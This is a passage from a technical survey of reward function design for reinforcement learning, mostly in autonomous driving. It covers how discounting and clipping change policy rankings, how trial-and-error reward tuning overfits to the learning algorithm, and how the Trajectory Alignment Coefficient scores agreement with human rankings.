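Knox distinguishes two discount factors that are easy to confuse. The problem's discount factor determines how to calculate a policy's return, and therefore which policies rank highest. The algorithm's discount factor is a training setting. Lowering it makes learning more stable but moves the algorithm's objective further from the task's. In the deep learning papers Knox has seen, this setting never exceeds 0.999 and is usually at most 0.99.

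*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) treated the discount as a training setting before Knox and colleagues did. It defines its problem without a discount and adds one only to make the algorithm's estimates less noisy, which also introduces some bias.

Experiments disagree on whether higher discounts give better results. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) trained an agent to generate formulas that predict stock returns, using discounts of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. A discount of 1 gave the best results, because lower values encouraged the agent to finish its formula early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of another algorithm, discounts above the usual 0.99 made learning less stable and tended to give worse results. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality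 criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds that a lower discount can help an algorithm learn when rewards are rare, but tends to favour policies that do worse in the long run.

Making the discount part of the objective can also make sense. Huegle's lane-choosing task never ends and gives up to 1 point every two seconds, so the undiscounted sum of rewards grows without limit under almost any sensible policy. With γ = 0.99, a perfect driver's total is 100, and the auditor can compare it with other policies' totals.

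*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal has no incentive to get there quickly unless it discounts. In the grid world, a reward of +1 on arrival gave the four-step and six-step routes the same return. With γ = 0.99, their returns are 0.970 and 0.951. But discounting doesn't always favor the route that is faster on average. A route that always takes 50 steps has a return of 0.611, while one that takes either 10 or 100 steps with equal probability averages 55 steps but has a higher expected return of 0.642. A penalty of 1 per step, without discounting, would rank the 50-step route higher.

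Knox recommends leaving the discount out of the objective for every task that ends. People don't value outcomes exponentially less the later they come, and a discounted total is harder to interpret than a measure such as negative time taken. The driving papers' evaluations mostly fit this advice. CARLA, for example, reports completed trips and distance between infractions, with no discount. If its designers wanted to improve those measures, they used the discount only as a training aid, and trained the agent on a ranking of outcomes that they had not chosen.

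### A penalty too far away to matter

Suppose a reward function gives a car +1 per step for 300 steps and then −500 for a crash on the next step. The plain sum is −200, so staying parked, at 0, ranks higher. With γ = 0.99, the two parts become:

- Driving: (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 95.1
- Crash: −500 × 0.99³⁰⁰ = −24.5

The crash now scores 70.6 and ranks above staying parked. The penalty would have to exceed about 1,940 to restore the order. In general, the penalty for a crash after n steps of driving must exceed (γ⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − γ), which grows exponentially with n.

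| Steps before the crash | Penalty needed without discounting | Penalty needed with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 1,940 |
| 600 | 600 | 41,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.3 million |

Discounting undoes a repair suggested earlier for CARLA's reward function. Raising the damage penalty to 600 gives the halfway crash an undiscounted return of −99, correctly below the parked car's 0. At the discount its designers probably used, the same crash returns about 132, and the penalty would have to be above about 3,260 to rank the crash below parking.

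The reversal affects the decision to set out. An agent discounts future rewards from its current state, so the penalty gains weight as the crash gets closer. In the example with the 500-point penalty, driving on has a negative return once the crash is 178 or fewer steps away, so a car that could predict the crash would do better to stop. Discounting therefore distorts choices with distant consequences, such as setting out in a snowstorm, more than it distorts emergency braking.

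### How far ahead the surveyed discounts reach

An agent's effective horizon is roughly the step length divided by (1 − γ). A reward that far ahead is discounted to a little over a third of its value. The last column of the table shows how much of a collision penalty remains when it is discounted to the start of the survey's assumed route, if the car crashes halfway along.

| Paper | Step length | γ | Effective horizon | Weight left on the crash |
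|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang 2018 (CIRL) | 0.1 s | 0.9 | 1 s | Almost 0 |
| Jaritz 2018 | 0.033 s | 0.99 | 3.3 s | Almost 0 |
| Min 2019 | 0.033 s (assumed) | 0.99 | 3.3 s | 0.1% |
| Dosovitskiy 2017 (CARLA) | 0.1 s (assumed) | 0.99 (probable) | 10 s | 5% |
| Toromanoff 2020 | 0.1 s | 0.99 | 10 s | 0.2% |
| Isele 2018 | 0.2 s | 0.99 | 20 s | 91% |
| Chen 2019 | 0.4 s per decision | 0.99 | 40 s | 73% |
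| Wang 2020 | About 1 s | 0.99 | 100 s | 75% |
| Huegle 2019 | 2 s | 0.99 | 200 s | No collisions |
| Cai 2019 (LeTS-Drive) | 0.1 s | 1 | No limit | 100% |

Eight of the papers use a discount factor of 0.99, but their horizons range from 3.3 to 200 seconds because their time steps differ in length. A discount factor is therefore hard to interpret without the step length.

Liang's one-second horizon is short enough to affect even braking. A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes hard, so it must start braking about 1.2 seconds before it would reach an obstacle. At that moment the collision penalty has 28 per cent of its full weight, compared with 89 per cent if γ were 0.99.

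Knox suggests calculating how long a reward takes to lose 90 per cent of its value. With 0.1-second steps, this takes 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and nearly four minutes at 0.999.

Some designers set the discount from the length of an episode. *XQCfD* (2026) sets the horizon to one fifth of the episode, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. At the start of a 600-step episode, a reward on the final step therefore counts for about 0.7 per cent as much as the same reward received immediately.

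Chen's agent holds each action for four simulator frames, which makes its horizon four times as long as it would be with a decision every frame. If the step length changes, the discount has to change too to keep the same horizon. For example, a discount of 0.99 every 0.1 seconds is equivalent to about 0.96 every 0.4 seconds.

Step length also affects undiscounted returns if the reward function gives a fixed amount per step. Isele's formula subtracts 0.01 points per step, and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. If steps lasted 0.1 seconds, the same formula would penalise waiting twice as heavily, and its indifference point would drop from 0.11 to 0.07 km per collision. CARLA's progress term avoids this problem because it rewards each metre rather than each step.

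### When discounting makes a function more cautious

Discounting Isele's rewards raises the indifference point. The calculation below uses the survey's assumptions about the intersection. It applies a discount factor of 0.99 per step, starting with the second step, and places the reward for arriving or crashing on the last step of the drive.

| | No discount | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving after 20 steps | 0.8 | 0.64 |
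| Crashing after 10 steps | −10.1 | −9.23 |
| Waiting for 100 steps | −1 | −0.63 |
| Probability of success at the indifference point | 0.835 | 0.871 |
| Kilometres per collision | 0.11 | 0.14 |

Discounting barely reduces the crash penalty, because the crash comes after only two seconds, but it shrinks the penalty for waiting, which builds up over 20 seconds, by more than a third. Waiting becomes more attractive compared with either outcome of crossing, so the car needs a better chance of success before crossing ranks above waiting. Placing the final reward one step later still gives 0.14 km.

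Discounting also makes the result depend less on the time limit. With the 60-second limit for an occluded intersection, discounting raises the indifference point from 47 to 114 metres per collision. At γ = 0.99, even an endless wait would subtract only 1 point in total.

Both this case and the 500-point reversal occur because discounting favours the option whose penalties come later. On a long drive that option is usually crashing, but at Isele's intersection it is waiting. The corrected figure is still far below any human crash rate, so it doesn't change the survey's conclusion about Isele's risk tolerance.

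### How often the ranking can switch

Knox gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two loops of two steps each. The first loop gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and the second gives 0 and then 2. The reward of 2 is discounted to 2γ at the moment of choice, so the second loop is better whenever γ is above 0.5.

*Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) describes how, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, the discounts from 0 up to 1 divide into finitely many intervals. The set of best policies stays the same within each interval and changes at the boundaries. Returns vary smoothly with the discount, so a tiny adjustment near a boundary barely changes any policy's return but can change which policy is best.

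The ranking of two options can switch and then switch back as the discount factor γ rises. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, compare an immediate reward of 1 with a sequence of 0, 6 and −8, which has a return of 6γ − 8γ². The sequence is better when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the immediate reward is better below and above that range. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that, for any set of intervals of γ, some choice of rewards makes two policies alternate as the best. Testing a reward function at two discount factors therefore can't establish how it ranks policies between them.

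Descartes' rule of signs limits how many times the preference between two fixed trajectories can switch as γ changes. The auditor subtracts one sequence of rewards from the other, step by step, and counts how often the difference changes sign. The preference can switch at most that many times. The drive that earned 300 points and then lost 500 has one sign change when compared with staying parked, so the preference switches once, at a γ of about 0.997.

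The best policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but the threshold depends on the task. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies this threshold in two-player games, which include single-agent tasks as a special case. It cites constructed examples with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) has to reach the order of 2^(n/3). Ordinary driving tasks may not need γ to be nearly that close to 1, but no fixed value, such as 0.999, is close enough for every task.

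In principle, a designer can compensate for a different discount by adjusting the rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that one can always construct a reward function with the same best policies at any other discount between 0 and 1. The result covers only the best policies, so the ranking of two worse policies, such as one that crashes the car and one that leaves it parked, could still reverse.

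Learning the reward function from behaviour doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires assuming a discount for the people observed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that several standard methods are not robust to any error in that assumption.

### How clipping erases a large penalty

Clipping limits each reward to a fixed range before the algorithm learns from it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained agents on seven video games whose scores differed greatly in scale. It used an extreme form of clipping during training, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, which allowed the same learning rate to work for all the games. The paper warned that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. According to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016),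 such an agent maximises how often it receives rewards instead of their sum, so it may behave quite differently.

Clipping may remove the whole safety standard from a driving agent's reward function. Knox describes a reward function that gives −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If staying parked scores 0, driving ranks higher only when the car arrives more than a million times per crash. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 reduces the collision penalty to −1, so driving ranks higher whenever arrivals outnumber crashes.

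Clipping every reward to the same range would also weaken Isele's milder penalty. A crash would score −1.09 and a 20-second wait −1, so crossing would rank above waiting even if the car crashed nearly 20 times for every arrival. Waiting out the 60-second limit would score −3, which is worse than a guaranteed crash.

Clipping is still used. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) adds up terms for speed, smoothness, progress and collisions at each step and clips the total to between −20 and 50. Once a collision brings the total to −20, increasing the collision penalty doesn't lower the reward any further.

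Designers have good reasons to limit extreme values, but they can do so without clipping the whole reward. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) capped only the penalty for high speed, not the main task term, in two robot balancing and positioning tasks. The cap reduced errors in the algorithm's value estimates and prevented performance from collapsing when the speed penalty had a large weight. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two other methods, which leave rewards unclipped and rescale or compress the values the network learns to predict.

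*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) groups clipping with discounting because both replace the true objective with one that is easier to learn. An auditor who reads only the published reward formula can miss either change.

### Running the ranking tests twice

An auditor can check for these effects by running the ranking tests twice. The first run uses the published rewards with γ = 1, and the second uses the rewards the algorithm receives, after any clipping, with the training discount applied once per decision. The table shows the results of the second run for the nine testable focus papers, without clipping and with the survey's assumptions otherwise unchanged.

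| Reward function | Crash | Idle | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Isele | −9.2 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chen | 520 | −29 | 914 |
| Dosovitskiy (CARLA) | 161 | 0 | 169 |
| Jaritz | 7,288 | 0 | 7,288 |
| Liang | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Min | 100.2 | 0 | 100.3 |
| Toromanoff | 99.8 | 15.8 | 100.0 |
| Wang | 158 | −991 (631 if the parked car's desired speed is 0) | 395 |

Discounting doesn't change how any of the nine reward functions ranks the crash and the parked car, so the survey's conclusions don't depend on ignoring it. But in several of them, it almost eliminates the gap between crashing and arriving. CARLA's halfway crash, for example, scores 95 per cent as much as an arrival with discounting, compared with half without it. For Jaritz, Liang, Min and Toromanoff, the difference is less than 1 per cent. These returns are calculated from the start of the drive. Just before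 the halfway crash, CARLA's car would still lose about 158 points of progress by crashing.

If a reward function ranks the trajectories wrongly at γ = 1, the designer should correct the rewards. If it ranks them wrongly only at the training discount factor, as CARLA's would with a damage penalty of 600, the rewards may be sound and the training setup needs to change. The obvious fix is to raise the discount factor, although this may make learning less stable.

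*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) describes another approach, which scores driving in 3.2-second chunks. Any collision replaces the chunk's entire discounted return with −5, so the penalty is the same wherever in the chunk the crash occurs. Discounting still has an effect over a whole drive.

A reward function can also fail only at γ = 1. If Isele's time limit were longer than 202 seconds, crashing would have a higher undiscounted return than waiting, but waiting would still have the higher return at γ = 0.99. The trained agent might behave well, but only because of its discount factor. Raising that factor later to improve long-range planning would bring the fault back.

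The second run only approximates what training optimises. Many algorithms improve a policy by small steps that are meant to raise its discounted return. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota, 2019) shows that these steps are usually calculated without one of the discount factors, and so need not increase any single quantity. In one constructed example, they lead to a policy that is the worst possible whether or not returns are discounted. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) offers a partial remedy, which is to raise the discount factor slowly as the learning rate falls. This restores the standard guarantees for the undiscounted return, which the survey calculates.

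## Tuning rewards by trial and error and overfitting to the learning algorithm

Clipping and discounting change a reward function's ranking to make learning easier for an algorithm, and designers often do the same by hand. They write a reward function, train an agent on it, observe its behavior, then adjust the function and retrain until they are satisfied. The seventh of the eight checks is a warning about this process.

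All eight groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions had used trial and error. Each started with a weighted sum of terms and changed the terms or their weights until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. These groups wrote all of the focus papers except Jaritz's and Liang's.

### Changing the problem to suit the solution

Suppose a simulated car does not move. The designer adds a small penalty for standing still, and the next car moves but clips the kerb. The designer then adds a kerb penalty and later reduces the weight on speed. After ten rounds the car drives acceptably, and the designer publishes the tenth reward function as the definition of the task.

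Knox and colleagues object to this in principle because the reward function is part of the problem and the algorithm is part of the solution, and designers should not change a problem to suit one candidate solution. Their practical objection is that the tenth function may work only in the conditions of those ten rounds. The designer probably used one algorithm and short training runs, and may then train the final agent for much longer. If the designer later compares several algorithms on the same reward function, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

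They accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune a separate shaping function this way, because shaping is part of the solution. A designer may also change the true reward after watching an agent, if the behaviour has changed the designer's view of what a good result is and the new function reflects only that view.

After cars slid along the guard rail in the rally game, the designers added a penalty for distance from the middle of the road. If they learned from the sliding that hitting the rail matters, they could have penalised contact with it. Distance from the middle is only a hint about how to avoid contact, so it belonged in a separate shaping function.

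A reward function tuned by trial and error can still rank trajectories well, so this check gives only a warning. Isele's and Cai's functions correctly rank staying parked above a crash, although they were tuned by trial and error, like most of the functions that get this ranking wrong.

### What practitioners do

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of this loop in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They first surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies' AI research divisions and two US universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Of the 24, 22 (92 per cent) had used trial and error to design their latest one.

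The practitioners could give more than one answer to most questions. To judge a reward function, 18 watched the trained agent, 15 plotted a performance measure and 12 watched the agent during training. Only two scored example trajectories, the method used for most of the survey's calculations.

Seven people had changed the reward function to close a loophole. Thirteen had changed it because the agent had stopped improving and they wanted to help it learn, which is a reason to adjust shaping rather than redefine the task. Fifteen had started from a function that somebody else had written, so a function fitted to one algorithm can easily end up being used with another.

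### Comparing 5,196 reward functions

Booth and colleagues describe a reward function as overfit if it beats an alternative in the setups used for tuning but loses to it across a wider range. A setup here means an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Write S(r, D) for the average true score of agents trained on reward function r in a set of setups D, and D₁ for the setups used for tuning. Then r₁ is overfit if some other function r₂ satisfies both conditions:

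S(r₁, D₁) > S(r₂, D₁) and S(r₁, D) < S(r₂, D)

Testing this requires a task with a known true score. Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and each meal prevents hunger for one step. The agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

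A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The true score is such a function, [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They discarded functions that gave "hungry only" at least as much as both fed states, since an agent would then do best by staying at the water. They report that 5,196 remained. The published rule would leave 3,996 of the 6,561 possible functions, so some detail of the description must be wrong, but each comparison used the same set of functions on both sides.

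They trained agents on every function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state. They repeated this with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and with learning rates (how far each new experience shifts the estimates) of 0.25 and 0.05. Every score is an average over ten runs. A second experiment compared Q-learning with A2C, DDQN and PPO, which use neural networks. Because these three algorithms take minutes to train, the second experiment used only 107 functions, all written by people in the observation study described below.

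Booth and colleagues ranked the functions by true score in each setup, then compared the rankings for each pair of setups using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column converts τ into the approximate share of pairs of functions that both setups ranked in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Setups compared | Functions | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
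|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
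| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |

A reward function that outperforms another in one setup therefore has little more than a 50% chance of outperforming it in a different setup. Some functions did well in one setup and failed in the other. For example, [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept the agent fed for about 47 steps per episode at a discount of 0.8, averaged over training, but only about 6 at 0.99. These figures come from 1,000 further runs, so chance can't explain the gap.

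The problem is probably somewhat smaller than the correlations suggest. Changing the discount factor can change which policy has the highest return, so the first three rows mix a change of learner with a change of objective. Changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best, but its correlation is just as weak. Averages over ten runs are also noisy, which pushes any correlation towards zero. In the original ten runs, one reward function scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, it scored about 139,000 with DDQN and about 15,000 with A2C, so the gap shrank but remained large.

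In the retests, rewarding the true score, or an equivalent function, usually worked well. The best function at a discount of 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the true score multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so the constant lowers all returns equally and the two functions rank all trajectories identically. In 1,000 runs at each of the other two discounts, this function did at least as well as the functions that had appeared best there. For PPO and A2C, the true score itself was the best of the 107. [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] fell behind only at the higher learning rate, by roughly 30 per cent.

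### The same problem with robots

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) found a similar dependence in Lunar Lander, a standard task in which an agent lands a small spacecraft. The paper paired three settings of PPO with three reward weights and tried 100 values of each. The best weight on distance from the landing site depended strongly on PPO's settings. The best weight on velocity depended on them less, and the best weight on tilting hardly at all.

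They then let a search program tune the reward weights, the algorithm's settings or both, judging every result by a fixed task score. For a simulated humanoid trained with an algorithm called SAC, the score was the distance walked:

| What the program tuned | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,273 |
| Reward weights | 5,284 |
| Algorithm settings | 4,881 |
| Both | 6,033 |

Tuning both gave no such gain on easier tasks, but it matched or beat tuning one alone in nearly every case. The task score stays fixed and the program adjusts only what helps the agent learn, so this is the kind of trial and error that Knox and colleagues accept.

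A reward function can also fail to carry over between algorithms on a more realistic robot. *FastTD3* (2025) introduces a fast algorithm for training humanoids and tests it with a reward function that was probably tuned for PPO. With PPO, the simulated robot walked naturally. With the new algorithm, the robot's arms jerked too abruptly for use on a real machine. Stronger penalties fixed the jerking, but when PPO was trained with those penalties, it learned slowly and produced a robot that walked too slowly to be useful.

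This kind of overfitting can mislead researchers as well as designers. Booth and colleagues give the example of an ablation study, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether it matters. If they tuned the reward function with the component in place, performance may drop without it simply because the reward function no longer suits the altered algorithm.

### Thirty people design a reward

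To see how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 participants from four US research universities, including 17 PhD students and 7 advanced undergraduates. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, so calling all of them experts overstates some participants' experience.

Each participant had about an hour to train the best agent they could for Hungry Thirsty, choosing the reward function, the algorithm and its settings. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The screen plotted the true score, the return under the participant's own function and a map of where the agent spent its time. Everyone had to train at least three agents and submit one final configuration. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6×6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4×4 grid.

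Participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 97 per cent used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. About half pointed out a specific error at least once before changing their function. Others guessed, including one who gave a state "some arbitrary small value".

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted function by computing its best policy directly, without a learning algorithm, and comparing that policy's true score with the best achievable. Of the 30 functions, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners. The other 16 (53 per cent) specified the wrong task for at least one layout that the participants knew could occur, an error that a better learning algorithm could not have corrected.

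To check for overfitting, Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that passed in the easier layout. They retrained agents on all of each participant's functions with DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 participants (68 per cent), a rejected function beat the submitted one with one or more of the algorithms by at least 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four more fed steps per episode. One participant rejected a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031.

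The 68 per cent figure is weaker evidence than the experiments with thousands of functions. It includes every participant who rejected a function that did better than the submitted one with at least one of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues compared averages over the three algorithms, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46 per cent. Overfitting also requires the submitted function to be the better one with the participant's own algorithm and settings, which neither comparison tested. Some participants may just have chosen badly after a few noisy runs.

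### Scoring states one at a time

The recordings suggest why so many functions specified the wrong task. Most participants (83 per cent) gave higher numbers to states they considered better, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The participant therefore set the reward to −1 for both, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Each number looks sensible alone, but the agent maximises the total reward over time. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the small grid, and the agent has just drunk. It can either go and eat or stay and keep drinking. Thirst takes ten steps to return on average, so the calculation below allows ten steps of eating and rounds off the reward on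 the last step.

| | Steps | Participant's reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 9 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 0 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | 9 × (−1) = −9 | 0 |
| **Whole trip** | 28 | **3.7** | **10** |
| **Stay at the water and drink** | 28 | 28 × 0.3 = **8.4** | **0** |

The best policy is to drink forever and never eat. The calculation overstates the value of a trip to the food, because an agent that sets out becomes thirsty before arriving about 61 per cent of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, the trip is worthwhile only if the reward b for being hungry but not thirsty satisfies 9b + 10 − 9 > 28b, which means b must be below about 0.05.

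Knowing about this problem didn't always prevent it. Another participant explained aloud that a positive reward for this state would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1]. With the food three steps away, a trip earns 11.35 and drinking for the same 16 steps earns 8, so the agent eats. At nine steps, the trip earns 14.05 and drinking earns 14, and the risk of becoming thirsty on the way makes drinking the better choice. The participant could have tested the function many times on layouts with the food nearby and seen nothing wrong.

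The driving papers contain rewards that look reasonable in the same way. For example, Chen's collision penalty cancels only the reward earned from about a fifth of a second of good driving. We can only guess whether the designers made the same mistake as the students, since nobody recorded them at work.

### Hand-tuning without training, and people without AI expertise

Reward weights are hard to choose even when no learning algorithm is involved. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set Lunar Lander's eight reward weights. The participants trained no agents. They saw 15 pairs of video clips and which clip a specialist had chosen from each pair. After every adjustment, they saw the returns their weights gave to both clips in each pair.

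Six of them also received a score for overall agreement with the specialist. The five without this score adjusted their weights 50 times on average, yet agents later trained on their functions landed on the pad in only 20 per cent of test runs. With five people, the reported standard error of 20 percentage points implies that one function worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. Five people are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that removing the training loop doesn't make the weights easy to set.

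On easier tasks, non-experts have done better than this might suggest. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. The participants then had to specify the behaviour both as a goal, by listing facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward, by scoring combinations of facts and actions. A program checked whether the best policy under that reward matched the video.

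| | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlighted facts becoming false, 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts only, without actions, 15 people | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier than rewards. In the main study, participants often listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which made the goal impossible to reach. Once the videos made such changes clear, participants did about equally well with goals and rewards. They still found rewards more demanding and took about 80 per cent longer to write them.

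The 47 per cent for non-experts happens to equal the share of Booth's participants whose functions passed in every layout, but the two tests are very different. Rani and colleagues used short tasks with no randomness, in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so nobody could make the mistake of rewarding an agent for drinking forever. The comparison fits the idea that people score behaviour reasonably well and go wrong mainly when rewards accumulate, although neither study tested this directly.

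### What watching an agent can reveal

Trial and error catches obvious faults, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers. A designer will notice if the car drives in circles to collect points. A subtle loophole is harder to notice because it only limits how well the agent performs, and the designer who sees decent driving has nothing better to compare it with.

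Designers also stop tuning when the behaviour looks right, so the faults left in the reward function are the ones that don't show in the behaviour. By the survey's figures, five of the seven testable functions from the eight groups rank a crash above staying parked. A designer whose agent usually reaches its destination has no reason to check that ranking.

Trial and error works especially poorly for rare events such as collisions. A designer who watches 100 km of driving without a collision can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash rates above about one per 33 km. Showing with the same confidence that the policy crashes no more often than the average 16- or 17-year-old driver would take about 337,000 km without a crash. By contrast, a designer can calculate the indifference point with a few lines of arithmetic.

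Some harm can't be seen by watching a robot, no matter how long. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems where language models run the tuning loop, describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

The best defence of trial and error is that designers often don't know what they want until they see an agent do something else. Few people would think to mention jerky braking before riding in a car that brakes that way. Knox and colleagues allow for this with their second accepted use. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for methods that treat a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definitive statement of it.

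A designer may struggle to tell whether a change to the reward reflects something new they have learned about the task or only helps the agent learn. One way to check is to keep recordings of earlier drives and rank them again before changing the true reward. If the designer's ranking is the same as before, and the existing function already matches it, the change is there to help the agent learn. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm. Researchers could then tune the second version separately for each algorithm they compare, and judge all the algorithms by the first.

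## Scoring agreement between a reward function and human rankings

Once a designer has ranked a set of recorded drives, an auditor can check a reward function against the whole ranking. A single contradicted pair, such as the crash and the parked car, proves that a function is flawed. But two functions that fail on that pair may differ widely on the rest, and a designer adjusting weights needs to know which one matches more of the ranking. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues introduced a score for this agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1.

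### Calculating the score

A person looks at pairs of trajectories and either picks the better one or calls them equal. The auditor then calculates the return of every trajectory and counts four kinds of pairs:

- P: the person and the returns agree on the order.
- Q: the person and the returns disagree on the order.
- X₀: the returns are equal, but the person has a preference.
- Y₀: the person calls the two equal, but the returns differ.

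The score is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

Statisticians call this score Kendall's tau-b. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and −1 means complete reversal. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + σ)/2, so a score of 0.5 means that three in four pairs are in the right order.

Suppose a passenger ranks six drives on the 1 km route that Knox and colleagues assumed for CARLA. The table gives each drive's undiscounted return under CARLA's published reward function and under two versions with a larger collision penalty.

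| Drive | Passenger's rank | Published | Penalty of 600 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives normally | 1 | 1,003 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| Stops safely after 800 m | 2 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Stays parked | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives, but drives part of the way on the sidewalk | 4 | 1,003 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| Crashes after 500 m | Joint 5 | 501 | −99 | −499 |
| Crashes after 900 m | Joint 5 | 901 | 301 | −99 |
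| **Pairs in the same order (P)** | | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| **Pairs in the opposite order (Q)** | | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| **Score** | | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

Six drives make 15 pairs, two of which are ties. The two arrivals have equal returns (X₀ = 1), and the passenger considers the two crashes equally bad (Y₀ = 1). The published function therefore scores (8 − 5)/√(14 × 14) = 0.21.

Raising the collision penalty to 600 corrects two pairs, and raising it to 1,000 corrects a third. The remaining errors all involve the drive on the sidewalk. No collision penalty can correct them, because the sidewalk penalty cancels when the car returns to the road.

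The score also stays at 0.64 if the penalty rises from 1,000 to the 113 million points that would match the average teenage driver, because both crashes already rank last. To distinguish the two penalties, the auditor has to include a gamble, ranked by its expected return. Suppose a car arrives 999 times in 1,000 and crashes halfway the other time. This gamble is worth about 1,001 points with the smaller penalty, which ranks it above staying parked, and about −112,000 with the larger one, which ranks it below. Anyone who considers one crash per 1,000 km unacceptable would agree with the second ranking.

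### Changes that leave the score alone

Two reward functions that rank everything identically should get the same score. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for two common changes, in tasks that never end:

- Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to every reward, never changes the score.
- Potential-based shaping is certain to leave the score unchanged if, and only if, the two trajectories in each pair share a starting state, or the same probabilities of starting in each state.

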